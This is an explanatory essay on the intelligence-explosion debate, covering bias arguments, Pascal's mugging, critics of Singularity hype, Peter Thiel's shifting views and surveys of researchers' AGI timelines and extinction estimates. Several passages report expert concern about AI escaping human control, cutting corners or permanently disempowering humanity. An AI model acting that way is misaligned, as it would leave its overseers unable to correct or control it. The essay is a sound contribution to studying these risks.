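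Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) blame a different bias, the tendency to underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can come about in many ways. They think an intelligence explosion is one of these. If there were five independent routes to it, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 41 percent. The 1974 article they cite, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, also describes the reverse error, in which people overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that need several things to happen together. Chalmers's argument has three premises, and if each is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only 34 percent. An intelligence explosion needs some route to AGI and then several further steps, so the first bias would lead people to underestimate its likelihood and the second would lead them to overestimate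 it.

### Planning at normal speed

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry more about what institutions would have to do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI that can speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then have to make a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, claims to resources in space and the moral status of digital minds.

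Nuclear weapons show how little time faster technological progress could leave for diplomacy. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, the United States used the bomb in August 1945, and countries began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If technology had advanced ten times as fast, the bomb would have followed the discovery by about eight months. If the treaty had still taken another 23 years, the world would have gone through 230 years' worth of technological progress, at the original pace, in that time.

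There is good reason to think ordinary planning would fail in an intelligence explosion, but that isn't evidence that planners have overlooked the possibility. A finance ministry that assumes 2 percent growth may never have heard of the idea, or may have considered it and found it too unlikely to include. Institutions can also act quickly when they have to. In 2020, regulators authorised coronavirus vaccines within a year of the outbreak. Investors may have their own reason to ignore the possibility. Peter Thiel has argued that they gain nothing by correctly predicting a catastrophe that leaves them unable to collect.

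### A small chance of something vast

Chalmers argued that the Singularity could bring cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or could destroy the human race. He therefore concluded that if there is "even a small chance" of it, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can improve the outcome.

Some proponents argue from expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. If there is a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that kills all eight billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Research that lowered the risk to 0.99 percent would save 800,000 lives on average, so it would be worth a great deal of money even though it would almost certainly make no difference.

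But the same reasoning can justify attention to any claim with high enough stakes. Yudkowsky himself gave the best-known example in 2007, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt. If we decided by expected value alone, anyone could take our money by inventing a terrible enough threat.

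One way to distinguish a serious risk from a Pascal's mugging is to ask whether anything besides the story itself supports the probability. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance is about one in a million per century. Astronomers still search for such asteroids, and few people call this a mugging, because craters and telescope observations provide evidence of how often they strike. The mugger offers no such evidence. The Singularity falls between these two cases, because researchers have no past intelligence explosions to count but can measure some of the things that would cause one.

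Chalmers's own version also differs greatly from Pascal's mugging. He didn't rely on a tiny probability, since he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and he asked people only to think about the subject, which takes little effort. He also argued that the subject is worth thinking about even if the Singularity never happens, because the argument for it raises hard questions about intelligence, consciousness and personal identity.

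The objection is much stronger against people who want to spend large sums or give up other goals. They need to show that their efforts would help, not only that the stakes are high. This is difficult because the same effort can have opposite effects. A warning that superintelligence would give its owner enormous power might persuade one reader to work on safety and another to build it first. When nobody knows which effect is larger, multiplying by the eight billion people at stake also multiplies the uncertainty.

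### Prophecy, hype and distraction

Some critics think the Singularity gets far more attention than it deserves. They call it "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief among some Christians that God will lift the faithful into heaven at the end of the world. The two ideas do resemble each other. Chalmers includes paradise and the end of humanity among the possible outcomes, and he discusses whether people could survive by uploading their minds to computers. Like religious prophets, some people have also predicted dates for the Singularity that passed without it happening.

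The Singularity's resemblance to religious ideas doesn't make it false. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began from a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation, but the evidence later favoured Lemaître. The resemblance can, however, explain why people might believe in the Singularity without good evidence. Many people want to escape death or to live at the turning point of history, and would like the idea whether or not it was true. The number of believers is therefore a poor guide to how likely the Singularity is.

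In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from a group of ideologies rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They call the group TESCREAL, an acronym in which the S stands for "singularitarianism". They claim that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, who produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

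As an objection to the intelligence explosion, this has the same weakness as the comparison with religion. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, which works regardless of why he wanted it. But Gebru and Torres are mainly asking who chose AGI as a goal and who pays for it, not how quickly AI could improve itself, and the history of an ideology can be relevant to those questions. If the people who design a technology value some lives less than others, they may accept risks on other people's behalf that those people would refuse.

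Money is a more direct reason for suspicion, because a company that says its product may soon transform the world looks like a good investment, even when it presents the change as a danger. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* mocks chief executives who promise an imminent utopia, which Sam Altman of OpenAI said would cost seven trillion dollars.

A company's announcement that superintelligence is near is weak evidence, because the company might well say so even if it were false. Suppose it would make the announcement 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 80 percent of the time if it were not. Someone who gave the claim a 10 percent chance beforehand should then raise that to only 11 percent. It makes sense to ignore most of what companies predict and look at results that outsiders have checked. Commercial interest also can't explain where the idea came from. Good and Vinge had nothing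 to sell when they made their predictions, and the AAAI panel noticed public excitement about the Singularity years before OpenAI existed.

The complaint about distraction would matter even if an intelligence explosion were fairly likely. Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine that the machine is sentient and no humans are involved, which helps to hide the poorly paid workers the industry depends on. Journalists, politicians and donors have limited time and money, so what they spend on superintelligence may leave less for these workers and for the people biased systems already harm.

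How much is lost depends on what the attention goes to. The AAAI panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, but it still recommended research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, which would help with both present and future harms. Speculation about digital minds in distant galaxies does not help with present harms. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols for each, instead of attempting AGI. Someone who feared an intelligence explosion could support the same policy, even if they thought Gebru and Torres were wrong about almost everything else.

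## What has Peter Thiel said about the Singularity?

Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has taken several sides in this argument. Like Chalmers, but earlier, he complained that people were ignoring the Singularity, and he funded some of the early research on it. He then spent more than a decade saying that technology was moving too slowly. Since 2024 he has mostly attacked people who want governments to control AI.

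### The 2007 summit

In September 2007, Thiel gave a talk on how to invest in the Singularity at the second annual Singularity Summit in San Francisco, held by the Singularity Institute, which he was funding. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* reports that he expected one company or team to take over the world and "be worth more than everything else put together". He thought the only sensible bet was on a Singularity that goes well, because someone who correctly predicts the end of the world still won't make much money. He also expected booms and busts to keep getting larger, as investors put everything into whatever they thought would bring unlimited growth.

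A prize that large would make prices unstable. Suppose the winner would be worth $100 trillion and investors see a 1 percent chance of a Singularity. That chance adds $1 trillion to the combined value of the companies that might win. If good news raises the chance to 3 percent, a Singularity is still unlikely, but their combined value rises by another $2 trillion, which bad news can erase.

Between sessions, Thiel gave an interview that Reason published in 2008 as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He compared the Singularity to a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down, and defined it as change that accelerates until it breaks "the fabric of how we would extrapolate it to the future". This definition combines the cause Kurzweil gives, accelerating technology, with the effect Vinge describes, the failure of prediction. When the interviewer suggested that the break would come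 from greater-than-human intelligence, Thiel answered that there were many versions of the Singularity, and that biotechnology or nanotechnology might cause it instead.

Thiel does not call AI "discontinuous" in the interview, and he does not seem to have done so since. The label is an interpretation of what he said about extrapolation, and a fair one if "discontinuous" means that forecasts stop working. But he did not predict a jump in level, and he described exponential growth as slow at first and then fast, which is a smooth curve.

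Thiel also declined to say how likely a Singularity was, because it could happen only once and nobody could run an experiment. He pointed out that nobody in the early twentieth century could have put a number on the chance of a communist revolution either, but people would have been wise to worry about one. He thought people could easily imagine the climate changing but had "just no imagination at all" about computers running the world. He supported the Singularity Institute because companies had no reason to fund work that might take 20 to 40 years to pay off and would benefit everyone a little, and governments and universities found it too unconventional.

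The interviewer asked about Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had urged people to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel replied that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them, and that only a "totalitarian world-state" could enforce a ban. He wanted free countries to develop the technologies faster. Nearly twenty years later, the same argument is central to his lectures.

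### Betting on the end of the world

In early 2008 Thiel developed his remark about predicting doom into a long essay, *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, which the Foresight Institute places in the February/March issue of the Hoover Institution's *Policy Review*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some possible futures would put an end to markets. Thiel calls them a "secular apocalypse", and in the definition reprinted by Casnocha, in *Peter Thiel’s Optimistic Thought Experiment*, they include wars that drive rich countries into fascism or anarchy as well as human extinction.
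2. In those futures, nobody can collect on a bet, because money has no value or there is nobody left to pay.
3. In all other futures, people who bet on collapse lose.
4. A bet on collapse therefore never pays, so investors act as if collapse won't happen.
5. Market prices then reveal little about how likely it is.
6. Investors should instead ask what has to go right for the world to survive, and buy what would be valuable in that case.

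Thiel's example is a company whose shares will be worth $100 if civilisation succeeds, which has a 1 in 10 chance. In theory, a share should cost $10. But a share is worth $100 in every world where investors survive, so they might pay up to $100.

This reasoning works if the investor's cash would become worthless in the same futures as the shares. In that case, an investor who pays $50 doubles the money if the world survives and loses nothing useful if it doesn't. But the investor could also spend the $50 now, which looks much more attractive if savings have a 90 percent chance of becoming worthless. This is why economists have looked for expectations about AI in interest rates as well as share prices.

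The second step also fails for smaller disasters. Investors who bet against American mortgages made fortunes in the financial crisis that was beginning when the essay appeared. Someone could even profit from a total catastrophe by betting that prices would fall as other people became alarmed, then spending the winnings before it happened.

A Singularity could ruin investors while leaving nearly everyone better off. For example, shares might become worthless if superintelligence made most goods almost free, or if a new government redistributed property. Thiel's forecast of a company worth more than everything else assumes that its shareholders would still own it afterwards.

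The essay is mostly about globalisation, not AI. Thiel treats three centuries of financial bubbles as premature bets on a peaceful, united world economy, and concludes that the boom under way when he wrote was either not a bubble or the greatest and last one.

### A Singularity that takes too long

At the 2009 summit, Thiel listed several dangers and asked the audience to raise their hands for those that worried them. According to a report in The New Atlantis, about 10 percent were worried about robots killing people and about 30 percent about the Singularity taking too long, which drew laughter and applause. Thiel said this last danger was rarely discussed but perhaps the most serious.

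His reason was that a society that borrows heavily needs growth to repay its debts out of future income. Suppose a country promises pensions that it can afford in thirty years if its economy grows by 3 percent a year. If it grows by only 1 percent a year, the economy will then be 44 percent smaller than planned. Thiel interpreted the financial crisis as a failure of technology to deliver the growth that lenders had counted on.

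The reporter compared this to a poker player claiming that a pair of threes should beat a flush because he has already budgeted the winnings for next month's rent. Needing growth does not make it possible. Thiel's argument also doesn't require a Singularity. Steady growth of 3 percent would be enough in the pension example, so the danger he describes is slow growth. A late Singularity is dangerous only if nothing else can provide faster growth.

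### Start-ups and aliens

Thiel taught a class on start-ups at Stanford in the spring of 2012. Blake Masters, a law student, posted his notes online, and Fortune (2014) reports that the two men later turned them into the book *Zero to One*. In a session on AI, Scott Brown, a founder of Vicarious, an AI company Thiel had invested in, told the class that he didn't expect a sudden takeoff. He thought there would be big gains in a few areas, society would adjust, and the process would repeat.

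The book's conclusion, "Stagnation or Singularity?", takes four possible futures from Bostrom: repeated collapse, a plateau, extinction and takeoff. Thiel is less interested in what a Singularity would be like than in whether people will build anything new at all. In an earlier chapter, he calls replacement by computers a worry for the 22nd century and says that until then computers will mostly complement people. He was thus treating AGI as at least 86 years away, seven years after his first summit talk.

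*What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* transcribes Thiel's answer to someone who asked at a lecture whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk. Thiel said that AGI would be like aliens landing, and that the first question would be whether they were friendly, not what they meant for the economy. He thought AGI unlikely to arrive soon, but considered it perhaps the one worrying area of technology, because nobody knew how to make it friendly. Someone replying to the transcript objected that people who answer like this confuse how dangerous AGI would be with how soon it would come. Thiel did separate the two to some extent, but he still worried less because AGI seemed distant, which makes sense only if the safety research will be finished before AGI arrives.

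The comparison with aliens explains why someone might expect economic statistics to miss the most important change. But it assumes that AGI would arrive complete, with its own aims. Companies build AI in stages and can test each version before building the next, unless the last stages happen too quickly for that. So whether AGI would resemble an alien landing depends partly on whether there is a discontinuity.

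### The stagnation thesis

Thiel explained his view of technological progress most fully in an interview, Conversations with Bill Kristol (2016). He distinguished globalisation, which copies things that work, from technology, which creates new ones. He claimed that there had been a great deal of globalisation since about 1971, but that technology had advanced quickly only in a "narrow cone" around computers. People in the 1960s had expected fusion power, underwater cities and much faster transport. He illustrated the slowdown with the *Back to the Future* films, whose characters travel from 1985 to 1955 and to 2015. By his account, daily life changed a good deal between 1955 and 1985, but only modestly outside computing between 1985 and 2015. He put stagnation at about 70 percent of what was going on, with acceleration and inequality accounting for the rest.

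Thiel saw the enthusiasm for AI as a symptom of this stagnation. He thought its optimism about computers hid pessimism about everything else, since people who hope that an AI will cure cancer may have given up on curing it themselves. He recalled that people in Silicon Valley were reading Joy's warning about runaway technology in the spring of 2000, when they should have been asking whether the internet companies' business models worked. He told Kristol that he was far more worried about a lack of good technologies than about evil ones.

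A theory of why people are excited about AI can't show whether AI will work, and Thiel's technical doubts look weaker now than when he raised them. He thought computers were still extremely far from understanding language well enough to translate it. He also suspected that the human mind was "mysteriously simple", and therefore that a lack of hardware hadn't held AI back. Language models now translate well, largely because developers used much more computing power.

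Thiel discussed the causes of stagnation with the podcaster Joe Rogan in August 2024, in the interview excerpted in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). The causes he listed included risk aversion, worse education and the possibility that scientists have already made the easy discoveries, but he gave particular weight to fear. He argued that after nuclear weapons, people became wary of any science that might destroy the world and regulated it until it almost stopped. Computers escaped this regulation, in his view, because their effects seemed confined to the screen.

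His example is nuclear power, which he thinks stalled because India's 1974 bomb showed how easily a civilian programme could lead to a weapon. Some forum users disagreed. One said the main danger lies in uranium enrichment plants, and another said regulators had blocked reactor designs that would have been harder to misuse.

Other critics dispute the slowdown itself. In 2009 Thiel said that real wages had not risen since 1973 and that Americans were working many more hours. A reader of The New Atlantis answered that average annual hours had fallen from 1,888 in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008, and that wages leave out benefits such as health insurance. He wrote that the total cost of employing someone had risen by 17 percent in the past four years. Consumer prices rose by about 10 percent in that time, so if his figure ignores inflation, inflation accounts for more than half of the increase. The reader's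 point about hours is stronger, though many households did work more because more women took jobs.

Philippon's finding that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts suggests a different objection to Thiel's thesis. If Philippon is right, productivity has risen about as much each year since 1970 as it did each year between about 1930 and 1970. Thiel could answer that airliners are no faster than they were in 1970. His thesis is more convincing about particular technologies that stalled than about the whole economy.

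### Second thoughts about AI

By November 2021, Thiel was more pessimistic about AGI. At a technology conference called COSM, he argued that human minds are a tiny subset of all possible minds, so programmers searching among the possibilities were unlikely to find a friendly one. He said the odds were "massively against us". This would follow if developers picked a mind at random, but they train models on human writing and correct their behaviour, and people dispute how well that works.

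According to Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider*, Thiel declined to say whether AGI would ever arrive and thought AI for mass surveillance was the more immediate problem. He also said that the Singularity enthusiasts he had known for twenty years now talked only about existential risk and wanted everything to slow down.

ChatGPT changed Thiel's opinion of AI but not of the people who fear it. In February 2024, he told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Political Theology*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, that large language models were "a big breakthrough". He said he had heard that they would solve all the problems in the US Mathematical Olympiad within three to five years. Seventeen months later, models reached gold-medal scores at the harder International Olympiad, though they did not solve every problem.

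Thiel saw a lot of truth in warnings about AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but he asked people to worry as well about a totalitarian world government, which he found at least as scary. He reasoned that nobody can stop a dangerous technology everywhere without controlling everyone. He mentioned a 2019 essay in which Bostrom considers very effective policing and global government as protection against such technologies. Cowen thought the world was more likely to fall apart than to unite. Thiel replied that he too would have expected chaos after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that governments had instead learned to monitor people and money far more closely.

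Thiel's argument requires a large step from global rules to a global state. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this has not produced a world government. His account of nuclear power suggests a better version of his complaint, which is that such rules can also suppress useful technology.

Talking to Rogan, Thiel was more sympathetic than usual to people who worry about AI. He doubted AI companies' promise of a superethical, carefully restrained AI, and said that an AI that cut corners and went "super haywire" was more plausible. He disliked the effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and often worry about AI, but he thought they were winning the argument and that governments would regulate or outlaw AI. That October, he told the Hoover Institution (2024) that people should take AI's apocalyptic potential seriously.

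Thiel gave his clearest estimate of AI's impact in June 2025, when he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that AI was "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. He compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps one percentage point a year to economic growth for 10 to 15 years. He wasn't sure that this would end the stagnation. Such a boost would make the economy 10 to 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, whereas in Christiano's "slow" takeoff the economy doubles in four years.

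### The Antichrist lectures

In September 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure who in Christian tradition deceives and rules the world before its end. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, traces the series from leaked recordings to two essays in the religious journal *First Things*, the second published in July 2026. In that essay, Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe describe a modern Antichrist who is not an obvious villain. He promises peace and safety, and uses fear of climate change, nuclear war or AI to gain control of the world. Thiel casts AI safety researchers as the Antichrist's unwitting helpers, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel used to fund, as an example.

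Bove (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* that he repeated the lectures there in March 2026, and that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". Shortly before, in a closed talk in Paris, Thiel had linked environmentalism and the regulation of technology to what he called the "end of modernity", according to an earlier article by Lichtenberg (2026).

On 30 June 2026, Thiel appeared at the Aspen Ideas Festival with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whom he had called hysterical in 2009 for fearing a divide between humans and superhumans. The organisers did not record the panel, but CNN, as quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *JD Vance’s puppet master having a very normal one* (2026), reported that Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". The pope had published a letter calling for strict regulation of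 AI, which Thiel said could make the United States lose its race with China, according to Common Dreams. The National Catholic Reporter interpreted these remarks as reflecting his theory of the Antichrist.

What he meant is clearer from his earlier interview with Cowen, where he said that China was slowly overtaking the West, that AI might upset this plan, and that people who want to stop AI are therefore doing what the Chinese Communist Party wants. But if the party does want AI stopped, an agreement with China should be easier to reach, which weakens the claim that only a world state could slow AI down. Thiel told Rogan that he wasn't at all sure he was right about the party.

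Thiel gave four more lectures in Nashville that autumn, on consecutive Monday evenings. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports that Thiel presented regulation as a step towards a "one world government". Politico obtained recordings of the 28 September and 5 October talks. According to Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon*, which relays Politico's report, Thiel said that Barack Obama and the pope were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular. Representatives of Thiel, Obama and the pope did not answer Politico's questions.

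### How consistent is he?

| Year | Size or timing of the change | Danger he stressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Beyond extrapolation; no date or odds | Leaving the technology to evil people |
| 2009 | May take too long | Slow growth |
| 2014 | AGI not before the 22nd century | Stagnation |
| 2016 | "Very hard to say" | Too little good technology |
| 2021 | Declined to say | Surveillance; unfriendly AGI |
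| 2024 | Language models are a big breakthrough | World government, at least as much as AI |
| 2025 | About as large as the internet | Stagnation |
| 2026 | No estimate reported | Regulation leading to world government |

Thiel's estimates of size can be reconciled because they apply to different cases. He expected one company to be worth more than everything else if a Singularity happened, and he expected AI as it stood in 2025 to be comparable to the internet. He has never given a date for a Singularity, and his guesses for when AGI will arrive have been later than those of most enthusiasts.

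Thiel's market forecasts conflict. In 2007 he expected ever larger booms and busts. In 2009 he told the summit that there would be no more bubbles for twenty years because people had become too wary. By 2016 he was talking about an "AI bubble".

The dangers he stresses have changed less. He has opposed a world state since at least 2007 and complained of slow progress since at least 2009. He thinks AI is only as important as the internet, yet sees its regulation as a road to the Antichrist. These views are compatible because his argument works even if AI isn't very dangerous, as long as people are frightened enough to give a government unlimited power.

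Thiel's two claims about stagnation are harder to reconcile. He has called it perhaps the most dangerous outcome, but he also told Rogan that without it "the whole world would be blown up" by now, or at least might be. If slow progress in physics protected people from worse weapons, slow progress in AI might protect them too. Thiel acknowledges this benefit but has not said why it should count for less for AI.

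### Money and critics

Thiel has backed both people who warn about AI and people who build it. A commenter on *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* calls him the Singularity Institute's top donor up to that time. According to Hagey (2025), Yudkowsky helped connect Thiel with DeepMind, and Thiel's conversations with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI. The forum user who posted the Rogan transcript calls Thiel a founding investor in OpenAI and a major investor in DeepMind. Mind Matters was therefore wrong to suggest in 2021 that he wasn't betting on AGI.

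Lichtenberg's main criticism is that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir sells surveillance software to governments, and strict rules could cost it money. But self-interest can't explain everything Thiel says. He made the same case against a world state in 2007, before he had most of these investments, and he told Rogan that the AI industry was doing a bad job of convincing people it would benefit them. Lichtenberg does not accuse him of insincerity.

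Other critics attack his ideas. Diehl's *Deconstructing the Worldview of Peter Thiel* calls them fundamentally flawed, including his view of progress. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026) summarises an analysis by David Gibson of Fordham University, who finds that Thiel's worldview, despite the Greek and the footnotes, is fairly standard American evangelicalism. Thiel says he talks about the Antichrist because nobody else does, but Gibson points out that Americans have been preoccupied with the end times for centuries. Motycka's *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* concludes that, after some six hours of lectures in Nashville, Thiel had never delivered what he promised.

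Lichtenberg also objects that the theory leaves no room for debate. Someone who thinks AI companies should submit to outside audits can be right or wrong about what the audits would find, how much they would cost and who should carry them out. If every such rule helps the Antichrist, those questions don't matter, and there is no way to tell a good rule from a bad one.

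## How seriously do experts, investors and governments take it now?

When Thiel and Chalmers complained that people were ignoring the Singularity, nobody had asked large numbers of AI researchers about it. We now have evidence of how likely experts think it is, how investors move their money, and what companies and governments do. What people do may not match what they believe about the Singularity. A researcher may put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent and carry on as before, and a company may spend billions on chips because it expects ordinary profits.

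### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* records its four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before most of the advances in coding agents. The main question is when there will be a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

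| Round | Respondents | Date for a 50% chance | Median chance of extinction or something as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The last column combines answers to two different questions. The first two figures, from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, cover "extremely bad" long-run effects such as extinction. The other two cover extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

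The dates depend heavily on wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that when AI Impacts asked in 2024 about the automation of all occupations, the date moved from 2042 to 2098, so quoting only 2042 gives half of the result. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggests that respondents may expect people to keep AI out of at least one job, which might account for some of the gap.

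The extinction estimates are also less precise than they look. In 2024 the mean estimate was 18 percent, well above the median, because a quarter of the researchers gave 25 percent or more. Only about 10 percent of those AI Impacts contacted responded, down from 15 percent in 2023. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who see little danger may not have opened the survey.

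AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the group paid people to respond, and that almost everyone who started the survey finished it. In 2023, researchers who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else. These facts are good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but they don't show how the people who didn't respond would have answered. If all of those people had given less than 10 percent, only about 4 percent of everyone invited in 2024 would have given 10 percent or more.

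Even that would be about 760 researchers, enough to show that some people in the field are worried. A self-selected sample can be much less representative. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question, and their median answer before the event was about 50 percent.

### The question about an explosion

News reports usually quote the dates and the chance of extinction, but neither shows how abrupt respondents expect the change to be. AI Impacts has also asked some of its respondents to judge a version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those asked in 2016 gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. In 2022, 54 percent did, and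 the share hardly changed in 2023. The median respondent in 2016 put the chance that technological progress would become about ten times as fast at 20 percent within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80 percent within thirty years.

Before language models became famous, the anonymous researchers were already much less dismissive than the AAAI panel of 2009 had been. But nearly half of them thought the argument was more likely wrong than right.

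In AAAI's 2025 survey, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can doubt that route to AGI and still expect a fast takeoff by another.

The news site Cybernews asked researchers directly about self-improvement in October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 percent of the 103 respondents said AI could already help create better versions of itself with little human involvement, and another 21 percent expected this within two years. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a third found it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, the first figure would have a margin of error of eight or nine points even if Cybernews had picked them at random.

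### A worry, but seldom the main one

In the 2024 survey by AI Impacts, 83 percent of researchers thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. These answers are consistent with the 10 percent median, because a researcher can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about something else. Deepfakes already exist, and people tend to start with the problems they can see when asked what worries them.

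Most researchers did not favour slowing down in 2024 either. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since. Nearly 40 percent of the Cybernews sample wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a survey, perhaps the same one, favoured slowing or stopping them. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the questions and samples differ.

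Researchers at the leading laboratories are probably underrepresented in the surveys by AI Impacts, because their employers publish less than they used to at the conferences the surveys draw on. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025, found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the laboratories, so this gap in the surveys could matter a good deal. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at AI research for their own use, so the public might not see an acceleration until it was well under way.

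Some AI lab staff now publicly give their own estimates of the risk from AI. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they can't control. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Even Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

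SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former AI laboratory employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not typical. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

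Staff at AI laboratories see unreleased models, so they may know something that academics don't. But many of them chose to work on AI because they already thought it would change the world, so their beliefs were probably unusual before they saw any of those models.

### Forecasters expect a slower curve

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) and members of the public. In its June 2026 results, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as AGI, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

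The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and superforecasters, experts and the public all expected it to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year. If it doubled every 4.2 months, the UK AI Security Institute's figure, it would reach about 6 hours by then and pass 8 hours early in 2027. The median forecast for reaching 8 hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Most of the panel therefore expected the trend to slow down, whereas an intelligence explosion would require it to speed up.

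In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts on AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Even this acceleration would be a discontinuity of only four years by AI Impacts' method, too small to count as "substantial".

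In a widely quoted result from the institute's panel, experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say a "rapid" scenario for 2030 matched reality best. This doesn't mean they gave the scenario a 23 percent probability. An expert who is certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose the scenario. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first presented the result as a plain probability and corrected its report after a reader objected.

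### Why an expected explosion should raise interest rates

Economists try to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the real interest rate, which is the return on savings after inflation. They do this because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the rate should be high if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction.

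1. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor than when they are rich.
2. People who expect to be much richer later therefore want to spend more now, by saving less or borrowing.
3. They can't all borrow at once, because somebody has to lend.
4. The interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.
5. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save, so a risk of extinction pushes the rate up too.

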